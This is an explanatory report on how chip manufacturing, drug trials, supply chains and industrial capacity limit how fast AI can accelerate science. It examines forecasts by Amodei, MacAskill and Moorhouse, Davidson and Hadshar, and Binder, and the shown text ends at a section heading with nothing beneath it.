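# Physical and supply-chain limits on how fast AI can advance science and medicine

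## What stands between an AI's answer and a working machine or medicine

AI systems can write software, propose new molecules and redesign electronic circuits, and they have become much better at all of these in the past two years. But a factory still has to make the chip, and doctors still have to test the drug in patients and wait for the results. Researchers disagree about how much this physical work and its supply chains will limit how fast AI can advance science and medicine. Some expect capable AI to compress decades of progress into a few years. Others expect automated industry, with robots building more robots, to reproduce itself in about a year. Sceptics think the slowest physical steps will set the pace for everything else.

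Much of the dispute is about how much of the work is thinking and how much is handling physical materials. The two are harder to separate than they sound, as one recent chip and an ordinary drug programme show.

### From a design to a running chip

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, designed a chip called Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom. It does inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer users' requests. OpenAI used its own AI models in the design work, so the chip gives some idea of what AI can and cannot speed up.

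The early work on a chip is nearly all thinking. Engineers decide what the chip should compute and how data should move through it, describe the circuits in code, turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires, and simulate the result to catch mistakes. This phase ends at tape-out, when they send the files to the manufacturer (*How a chip is designed*, an introductory guide). Chips have so many transistors that engineers relied on software for this work long before language models existed. Apple's A17, for example, has 183 million per square millimetre, according to the same guide.

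AI models now improve chip circuits. In an account of its chip-design work, OpenAI says it first used a model on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. It estimates that changes the models proposed shrank the circuitry in one of the chip's two main arithmetic units by about 13% and in the other by about 10%. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI also reports that its work with the chipmaker AMD improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% on circuits that AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised. It equates this with roughly a year of progress in less than five months. These are OpenAI's own figures, though AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacturing.

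The time this saved is harder to estimate. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement put the path from design to tape-out at nine months. A chip of this class usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. But *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to the middle of 2024 and counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Both figures could be right because they count from different starting points, but 16 months seems the fairer comparison with a norm measured from concept. On that basis, the project saved between a third and a little over half of the usual time. Neither figure separates the contribution of AI from that of a focused team with an experienced partner.

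After tape-out the work becomes mostly physical. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that reportedly makes Jalapeño, runs fabs, the factories that build up circuits on silicon wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that each processor then needs 216 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory, beside it. Engineers next power up the first samples and look for faults. This again requires thinking, but it cannot begin until they have a chip to test. A third company, Celestica, builds the boards and racks, and a full system joins 2,048 processors. The systems also need a building with enough electricity. On 1 December 2026, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report, which Reuters could not verify, of talks about a data centre for some 300 megawatts of the chips. At 700 watts per processor, 300 megawatts could power at most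 about 430,000 of them.

Sixteen months from mid-2024 puts tape-out, when the design files were finished, near the end of 2025. Engineering samples were running AI models in the lab by June 2026, according to *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom* (Avcıoğlu, 2026), and OpenAI was installing the chips in its own systems by the autumn. Getting from finished files to first use therefore took roughly a year, though not all of that was physical work, since engineers were also debugging and writing software.

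### From a target to a medicine

A drug programme starts with a target, a molecule in the body that plays an important part in a disease. Even this first step requires laboratory work, because researchers combine computer studies with tests on cells and analyses of genes and proteins. In the discovery stage, chemists look for a compound that acts on the target. AI can propose candidates quickly, but somebody has to synthesise them and measure what they do. Preclinical researchers then test the compound's safety in cells and animals. The drug next goes through three phases of clinical trials. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 tests in a larger group whether the drug works. A regulator then reviews the evidence, which is a matter of reading and judgement. Throughout the programme, the company also has to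 manufacture enough of the drug to test and later to sell.

The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* gives typical durations of about six years for discovery, two to three for preclinical work, four to seven for trials and six to twelve months for review, or very roughly 12 to 17 years in total. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, cites an analysis in which trials and review take longer. In that analysis, a successful drug takes 10.5 years on average from the start of Phase 1 to authorisation: 2.3 years in Phase 1, 3.6 in Phase 2, 3.3 in Phase 3 and 1.3 in review.

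Nine years of trials is much longer than four to seven. Part of the gap probably comes from what each source counts, because a drug's time in a phase can include planning the next trial and analysing the last one, as well as treating patients. This affects estimates of what AI can do, since it might shorten the paperwork and analysis counted as clinical time but might not shorten some of the bench work counted as discovery.

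### Four kinds of physical limit

Delays along these chains have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some steps have a fixed time, which is the part of their duration that more effort, money or intelligence does not shorten while the method stays the same. If a safety study calls for dosing animals for six months, a company with twice the budget and far cleverer scientists still waits six months. However, a cleverer scientist might find another method to learn the same thing.

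Limited capacity is a different problem. Memory makers know how to produce high-bandwidth memory, but to produce more of it they must first add production lines. That involves a lead time, the wait between ordering a machine, part or building and having it in working order. A better processor design does not increase the supply of the memory that has to sit beside the processor. The market research firm TrendForce expects the average price of this memory to rise by as much as 121% in 2027, partly because supply is short, according to *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The report also describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, travelling to South Korea and Taiwan to meet the heads of the firms that make memory, processors and servers.

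Missing know-how holds up a project when nobody on the team has done the work before. A lot of industrial skill is tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but have not fully written down, and which they usually pass on by working together. OpenAI had never brought a chip to production, and it relied on Broadcom to turn the design into silicon. To keep to its schedule, OpenAI also chose a familiar part, an established AMD processor, to manage the Jalapeño chips in each rack. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that Nvidia's newer alternative was less mature and that OpenAI's partners already had some experience with AMD's.

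Scarce materials are the remaining kind of limit. Chip fabs, for example, use helium to cool wafers, and nearly all of the world's helium comes from a handful of countries as a by-product of natural gas. A chipmaker that runs short can't buy more, at least not quickly.

The four limits overlap. For example, high-bandwidth memory is scarce partly because so few firms know how to make it, so a capacity problem may turn out to be a know-how problem.

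Permission and institutions also limit progress. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Karthik Duraisamy, an engineering researcher who works on turbulence, sorts the obstacles to scientific progress into five groups: deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. Rules are a physical limit only where they set the length of a physical step, as when a regulator asks for another year of follow-up and the trial takes a year longer. The 1.3 years of review in the RAPS figures are a different kind of delay, because nobody is waiting on a patient or a machine.

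### What faster thinking can and cannot buy

A formula from computing gives a first estimate of how much all this matters. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl asked how much faster a program would run on many processors if only part of it could be split among them. The same reasoning covers any job in which one part speeds up and the rest does not:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and k is the factor by which that part speeds up. If the job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part now takes p/k. S is the old time divided by the new total. As k grows without limit, p/k approaches zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

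An illustrative drug programme takes 12 years, with 4 years of thinking and 8 of physical work done one after the other, so p is one third.

| Thinking becomes | Years of thinking | Years of physical work | Total years | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 10 times faster | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.43 |
| 100 times faster | 0.04 | 8 | 8.04 | 1.49 |
| instant | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 |

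Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold speed-up in thinking, and making it instant would save less than five months more. Even with instant thinking, a company would have to cut the physical work from 8 years to 1.2 to finish the programme ten times sooner. The possible speed-up is somewhat larger for Jalapeño, which took about 16 months before tape-out and about a year after it. Instant design would have cut the total from 28 months to 12, a speed-up of 2.3 times.

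The ceiling on the speedup depends heavily on p, the share of what holds a field back that AI could address, and p is usually a guess. As an illustration, Duraisamy supposes that this share is perhaps 90% for pure mathematics, which gives a ceiling of ten, and perhaps 30% for commercial aviation, which gives about 1.4. Small errors matter a great deal when p is high. Using 95% instead of 90% would double the ceiling for mathematics. Economists have built a related idea, the weak link, into models of growth.

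The formula's more serious flaw is that it treats the physical work as fixed, when better thinking can also eliminate steps or let them run in parallel. If a computer model predicted liver damage well enough, it could replace an animal study and save the time that study takes. In the 12-year case, eliminating 2 of the 8 physical years on top of instant thinking raises the speed-up from 1.5 to 2. Companies often run studies in sequence because they want the first result before they pay for the second. A company that could predict the first result with some confidence might start both at once, at the risk of wasting the second if the prediction is wrong.

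Better thinking can also make physical steps succeed more often. Suppose a company can run ten drug programmes at a time and one in ten works. If better choice of targets raises that to two in ten, the company gets twice as many medicines from the same laboratories and trials, though no single medicine arrives sooner. Amdahl's formula leaves out this gain because it covers only the time taken by one job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) points to a similar counterpoint from computing, Gustafson's law, in which extra processing power is used to do more work in the same time.

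The formula also omits queues, which have the opposite effect. It assumes a physical step takes the same time however many designs arrive, but when a fab or a memory line is already full, faster design mostly makes the queue longer. Something like this may already be happening inside AI research. Tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and computing power could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

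Assuming that thinking becomes instant is generous. In Liang's model, people still have to specify what they want and check what they get, so human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task as long as a fixed share of the decisions is new to the AI. Liang acknowledges that an AI able to learn during the task could break this result. Even if the result holds, it may not matter much where physical work takes most of the time. In Liang's simulations, an AI that correctly infers 99% of what its users want cuts human effort about seventeenfold compared with one that infers nothing. If time fell in proportion to effort, the four years of thinking in the drug programme would become about three months.

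### Research ability at the end of 2026

Current AI systems are well short of doing research on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and agents have done worse in outside tests of more open-ended work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked agents to match a recent advance in training methods that they had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of its gain. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents spent up to six days on the questions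 behind two unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected both results. All of these tests concern AI research, where experiments run on computers and an agent can try again within hours.

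## The case that AI will compress decades of science and medicine into a few years

People who expect AI to compress decades of science into a few years are thinking of systems much more capable than today's, which could do the intellectual work of the best scientists. They predict that such systems will make progress about ten times faster, even though experiments will still take time.

The best-known version of this argument is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicted that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, so he has some expertise, but he also has a commercial interest in the prediction because he runs the AI developer Anthropic.

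### Powerful AI and what holds it back

The 5 to 10 years start when what Amodei calls "powerful AI" exists. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work on its own for days or weeks, and although it has no body, it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

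He thinks such a country would achieve something between solving everything in days and adding very little. To reason about this, he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal returns to intelligence are how much faster or better a task is done when more intelligence is applied and everything else stays the same. These returns may be small when a task is short of something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot.

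He lists five things that can limit those returns:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one. A project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration, which is a fixed time in the sense used earlier.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
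- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- People impose limits, through laws on clinical trials, for example, or through reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws set limits too. Computation needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit erased, and a chip becomes unreliable if its transistors are too densely packed.

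Amodei thinks the limits that matter most in biology are the speed of the outside world, the need for data, and biology's intrinsic complexity. Human constraints also matter once trials begin. The first three limits make each other worse. Growing a cell culture can take days or weeks, and the data may still be poor. Amodei used to measure proteins in bulk, and he notes that such measurements often don't show which type of cell the proteins came from.

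Amodei expects these limits, except for physical laws, to constrain intelligence heavily at first and less over time. Scientists might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn only from live animals, or AI might help them build the instrument that collects the missing data. This prediction is hard to test because it depends on methods that nobody has invented yet. His proof of principle is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which does show that software can replace a lot of slow laboratory work. However, DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and it is less clear what AI could do in a field without equivalent data.

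Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but he writes in a footnote that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit this effect. He adds that analysing those factors matters most for the speed of science outside AI. He and the sceptics therefore agree that physical limits will constrain progress, but disagree about how much and for how long.

### Ten times as many discoveries

Amodei bases the tenfold figure on his view that a very small number of discoveries, roughly one major one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, genome sequencing, better microscopes and mRNA vaccines. He believes that most other progress in biology and medicine follows from discoveries like these, and that with many more talented researchers they could come at least ten times as often. At ten a year,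 50 to 100 years' worth of these discoveries would arrive in 5 to 10 years.

He gives three historical reasons for thinking that talent is what limits these discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make them, and the same people often make several, which suggests skill rather than a long random search. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. And the successful projects were often small and unfashionable, so money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint.

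These are an experienced biologist's impressions, without a count to support them. People who make several discoveries may also have the best-equipped laboratories, which could explain the first. His main example of a late discovery is also weaker than it looks. He says that biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, and took another 25 years to see its use in gene editing. But in 1987 researchers had noticed only some odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. Nobody realised that these belonged to an immune system until around 2005, when several groups searched DNA databases and found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Those databases were far larger than any available in the 1980s, so a lack of data may explain much of the 25-year delay. The remaining seven years or so, from recognising the immune system to using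 it as an editing tool, fit his argument better.

He calls it a guess that discoveries would come ten times as often, rather than just more often. History suggests that more good biologists would make more discoveries, but it can't show what millions of them would do, because nobody has tried anything close to that.

He is also very sceptical of 100 years of progress in 1 year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments and equipment need a certain number of rounds of trial and error. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, even though the average speed-up is at least a hundredfold in both cases. He finds the longer period more plausible because it leaves time for several rounds of experiments, and scientists could run a great many experiments in each round. He therefore treats physical work mainly as a delay, and much less as a limit on how many projects can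 run at once.

### If discoveries have to wait for instruments

To see how much a delay would matter, suppose AI starts enough projects to yield ten major discoveries a year, but each project first needs some years to build instruments and collect data. Until the first of these projects produce discoveries, older projects continue to yield one a year. The totals below count each discovery as one year of progress at the old pace.

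| Wait before a new project pays off | Years of progress in 5 years | Years of progress in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 |
| 1 year | 41 | 91 |
| 3 years | 23 | 73 |
| 5 years | 5 | 55 |

The forecast holds up fairly well over ten years, since even a five-year wait leaves more than 50 years of progress. But it is fragile over five years, when a three-year wait cuts the gain by more than half.

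But this assumes that the projects don't depend on one another. Suppose a century of biology normally includes six tools, and scientists need each one to start work on the next. Fitting all six into ten years would leave 20 months to design, build and learn from each. If each tool took three years, the sequence would take 18 years however many copies of the AI were working on it. Amodei thinks that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, are independent. The tenfold figure depends heavily on this, but at least one discovery, CRISPR, had to wait for another technology, large sequence databases.

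Amodei's argument is also weak on progress that doesn't come directly from major discoveries. If these discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, making discoveries ten times faster speeds up progress overall by a factor of 5.5, which gives roughly 28 to 55 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei would answer that the other half mostly follows from the discoveries. That is probably right in the long run, but a treatment based on a new tool still needs its own years of development. His forecast partly relies on very effective drugs getting through trials in about a year.

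Some results would take longer to confirm than to achieve. Amodei's list of possible advances includes doubling the human lifespan, but he concedes that people might not know within the 5 to 10 years whether it has happened.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reach a similar number in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They ask how fast total research effort could grow, rather than counting discoveries.

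The number of human researchers, adjusted for their productivity, grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI copies that could be run by about 25 each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI's research effort will probably match that of all human researchers within two decades. After that, total research effort would grow at AI's rate rather than 4% a year.

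They describe this as growth about 600 times faster than that of human research effort. They get this figure by dividing one percentage increase by another, counting a 25-fold rise as 2,400%. Measured in doublings per year, AI effort grows about 80 times faster, which is still a large enough difference for their conclusion.

They also don't assume that current trends continue. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer increase the size of training runs by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Better algorithms still multiply research effort 2.5 times a year and additional computing power doubles it, so effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over a decade. In the aggressive scenario it grows about a hundred trillion-fold. A later passage gives the conservative figure as ten billion-fold, but the yearly rates compound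 to about ten million-fold.

Even the conservative scenario requires the computing power available to run AI to grow a thousandfold in ten years, and most of that growth has to come from new chips and the electricity to run them. Without that growth, better algorithms alone would multiply research effort about 10,000-fold.

### From more research to more progress

Ten million times as much research doesn't bring ten million times as much progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. In almost every field that economists have studied, each further advance takes more effort than the last, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. And people who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. A standard equation that includes both is:

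g = θ × R^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is the amount of research effort, A is the current level of technology, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. A larger β means progress gets harder more quickly as technology advances, and a λ below 1 means doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over ten years, or roughly double every year, to produce a century of progress at the recent rate in that time. Their conservative scenario would produce more than 300 years of progress. The equation above gives similar results if effort normally grows by 4% a year and λ is 1. A century of progress in a decade then requires about an 850-fold increase in effort, and a ten-million-fold increase produces about 316 years. The value of β does not affect these results, because it slows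 the ordinary century as much as the compressed one.

If duplication is much worse, so that four times the researchers only double the rate of progress (λ = 0.5), a century of progress in a decade requires a much larger increase, about 25,000-fold, which better algorithms alone would no longer provide. But a ten million-fold increase would still bring around 220 years of progress. The argument can therefore hold even with severe diminishing returns, as long as AI effort counts fully as research effort. That is a large assumption, because R has always included people running experiments, and AI would contribute almost entirely thinking.

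### How much experiments would slow this down

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that thinking becomes less and less useful unless laboratories and equipment grow with it, and that some experiments, such as human drug trials, are hard to speed up. But they doubt that these limits would prevent a century of progress in a decade.

They answer in part that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, they write, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance enough to make up for it. This is a reasonable point about technology as a whole, but it means their conclusion gives little direct support to Amodei's forecast for medicine. They themselves name drug development as an area where progress would be less explosive.

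The idea of a century of progress in a decade also raises the question of what counts as progress. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the idea by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The first Moon landing would come in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test about 200 days after the discovery of fission. Both took a great deal of building and testing, so a decade with a century's worth of new mathematics but very little new hardware would not look much like that.

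They also expect AI to get far more out of each experiment. If experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, with people doing the manual work at first and robots doing it later. Getting far more out of each experiment is plausible where researchers now design experiments badly or analyse the results only in part, but evidence from laboratories is needed to show how much room for improvement that leaves. Better design and analysis would help less with an experiment that is already well designed but takes three years to run.

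Finally, unlike human researchers, AI systems could be expert in many fields at once and spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem. These advantages are good reasons to expect better ideas, but they don't make the physical work any faster.

To allow for physical obstacles, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the required growth in research effort up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. The resulting 10,000-fold growth is still a thousand times less than the conservative scenario provides. But they don't derive the factor of ten from data on how long experiments take or how many laboratories exist. This kind of allowance also works only if more thinking can always make up for less experimenting, though at a worse rate. If a result depends on a measurement that nobody has made, more thinking may not be able to replace that measurement, even with the spare factor of a thousand.

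They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI researchers have been less confident about a quick acceleration. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked them how likely technological progress was to become dramatically faster once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty, hardly changed since 2016. A decade falls between those two periods, so the survey doesn't contradict the forecast, but it suggests that many in the field expect a lag.

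### What has changed since

The June 2025 version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the same current growth rates as the version Forethought published in March, but differs slightly in how firmly it states some claims.

Amodei has kept his forecast but now worries more about new drugs being held up by regulation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word and wrote that it could be one to two years away. In 2024 he had stressed that much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, so better drugs would go through faster. He still expects that, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he estimated that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline and warned that without reform AI would "jam or overload" it.

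Amodei's predicted dates have hardly changed. In 2024, he thought that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 and that, if it did, the medical advances would come in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which gives the same dates.

In the same essay, however, he called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, he argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If those levels are similar to those of powerful AI, the medical advances would presumably also arrive a year or two later.

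## The case that automated industry could double itself in about a year

The forecasts of a century of progress in a decade depend on people building instruments, laboratories and chips, and allow for the delays this causes. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, for example, computing power doubles ten times in a decade, growing a thousandfold. Some researchers think AI could do the building too, by controlling robots that make more robots and factories.

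An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build and run more machines without human labour. If automated industry could double itself in about a year, a shortage of laboratories, chip factories or drug plants might last only a few years. Some steps would still take a fixed amount of time, but companies could run far more experiments at once.

### From better-directed workers to machines that copy themselves

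Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of this growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note. They expect the growth to begin after AI has taken over much of the world's thinking, because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect, while records of office work are plentiful. It would also be slower at first, because a developer can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it is trained, but factories would need years to produce millions of robots.

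In the first stage, AI directs human workers. The workers might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch and advise them as they work, and it could use the same data to improve how whole factories run. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that individual workers become about twice as productive, that better organisation multiplies output by about three, and that people who have lost office jobs to AI roughly double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10.

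The first two factors come from existing differences between workers and between firms. Studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But a firm may be ahead because of its location or the prices it can charge, and AI can't copy those. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, examined similar gaps between American factories in part three of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He attributes only about a third of the gap to problems AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. By his figures, fixing them would raise the average factory's output by roughly 15% for the same inputs.

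Binder's measure counts machines and materials as well as labour, so it isn't directly comparable with a threefold gain per firm. But it is probably the better guide to physical output. Even with excellent workers, a steelworks needs ten times as much ore, and more furnaces, to make ten times as much steel. A tenfold gain therefore looks too high for this stage unless a lot of equipment is idle.

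The second stage starts when robots can replace the workers. A network of factories would collectively reproduce itself, with some factories making parts for the machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long such a network would take to double.

In 2022, US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital they owned. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital was worth. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour, and that better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. They conclude that automated industry could double itself in roughly a year or less.

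The other estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock as well as a very good worker might do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes the robot, and doubling every five months would require new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the figure to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would replace the paid mental work in making robots. They trust this estimate less than the first. At the end of the note, they settle on "a few years" for real-world conditions, longer than the one year they give in the main text. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

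Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubles. For the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve, and they think robots will take between one and five doublings. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves.

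If the robot population first doubles in a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years and the next three take eighteen months. After 15 doublings, in a little under six years, there are about 33,000 times as many robots, and the population doubles every eleven days. For this to happen, factories, power stations and mines would all have to become cheaper at a similar rate. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

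The third stage is manufacturing with very small machines, which Davidson and Hadshar call nanotechnology. A later podcast page, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, calls it atomically precise manufacturing. Small organisms tend to reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the limit on how fast machines could double. These organisms show that complicated things can reproduce that quickly, but they grow by eating food that other organisms have already made, and none of them can make a motor or a microscope. The evidence for this stage is much weaker than for the second, which relies on machines that already exist.

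### What every industry buys from every other

Davidson and Hadshar's estimates use averages for manufacturing or the price of one robot, neither of which shows whether steelmakers, power companies and builders could all expand together. Binder addresses this with input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

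*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder assumes that this AI can operate robots and that no other technology improves. With labour no longer scarce, the economy could reinvest nearly everything it made. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

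The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. An economy with only one good, which serves as both material and machinery, illustrates the method. Let a be the amount of the good used up to make one unit of output, b the amount of capital needed to produce one unit a year, d the share of capital that wears out each year, and g the growth rate.

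Each unit of output leaves 1 − a for investment. The economy needs g × b of this to expand and d × b to replace worn-out capital, so 1 − a = (g + d) × b. But if capital takes L years to build, today's investment has to meet the needs of an economy that will by then have grown by a factor of e^(gL). Including this and dividing by b gives:

(1 − a)/b = (g + d) × e^(gL)

Suppose half of output goes to materials (a = 0.5), producing one unit of output a year takes 0.6 units of capital (b = 0.6), and 8% of capital wears out each year (d = 0.08). The left side is then 0.83. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by g.

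| Building lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 0.55 | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 0.34 | 2.0 years |

A construction lag slows growth without stopping it, because new projects can start before earlier ones are finished. It also reduces the benefit of better machines. Halving b, the capital needed per unit of output, shortens the doubling time from 0.9 years to 0.4 if building is instant, but only from 1.5 years to about 1 with a one-year lag.

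Binder solves the equivalent problem for the whole US economy. The detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 of the 402 industries in the 2017 tables. He replaces a, b and d with large tables of numbers that show, for example, how much steel goes into each dollar of machinery and how much machinery a steelworks needs. He then looks for the mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate, with each producing just enough for the others. The maximum growth rate is the highest rate at which this is possible.

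The doubling time depends on how many hours factories run and what the calculation includes. In the table below, "Emergency" means staffing every plant around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance. "Non-stop" means running without any stops, which is the theoretical maximum. Each row adds to the one above it, and the doubling times follow from Binder's growth rates.

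| Included in the calculation | Today's hours | Emergency | Non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Time to build and install capital | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

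Binder thinks an automated economy would operate somewhere between the emergency and non-stop columns. The figures for building time assume that materials spend an average of six months in unfinished buildings and one month in unfinished equipment. Because materials arrive gradually, the six-month average corresponds to a building that takes about a year to finish. The result doesn't depend much on these values. If the averages were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy would still double in about a year and a half at emergency hours, before allowing for costlier mining or for consumption.

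Binder's essay also gives a doubling time of 20 months if people consume half of output. That is twice the ten months he finds for instant construction, so it seems to leave out construction delays. The table's 2.2 years is a better figure for an economy that has these delays and consumes much of its output. Binder argues that competition between firms and countries would push reinvestment higher. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics as much as about industry.

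Binder considers the estimate conservative because 2017 production methods suit human workers. Automated firms wouldn't need most offices, and their vehicles wouldn't need cabs. With growth this fast, it would also make sense to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. The American economy of 1947 used more labour and less machinery for the same output. On his figures, it could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's economy if labour had been free. The third part of the series combines changes like these and arrives at a doubling time of four to eight months. But some of the inputs are weak, because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated how far engineers could cut back each type of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates.

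A commenter on the same part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested making everything smaller. The commenter argued that most industrial processes run about five times as fast in a plant one-fifth the size, which would cut the doubling time to about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors are among the exceptions. The idea resembles Davidson and Hadshar's third stage but doesn't need atomic-scale machines. Nobody has yet built such a plant, so the five-week figure is only a calculation.

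### Why the first doubling would take several years

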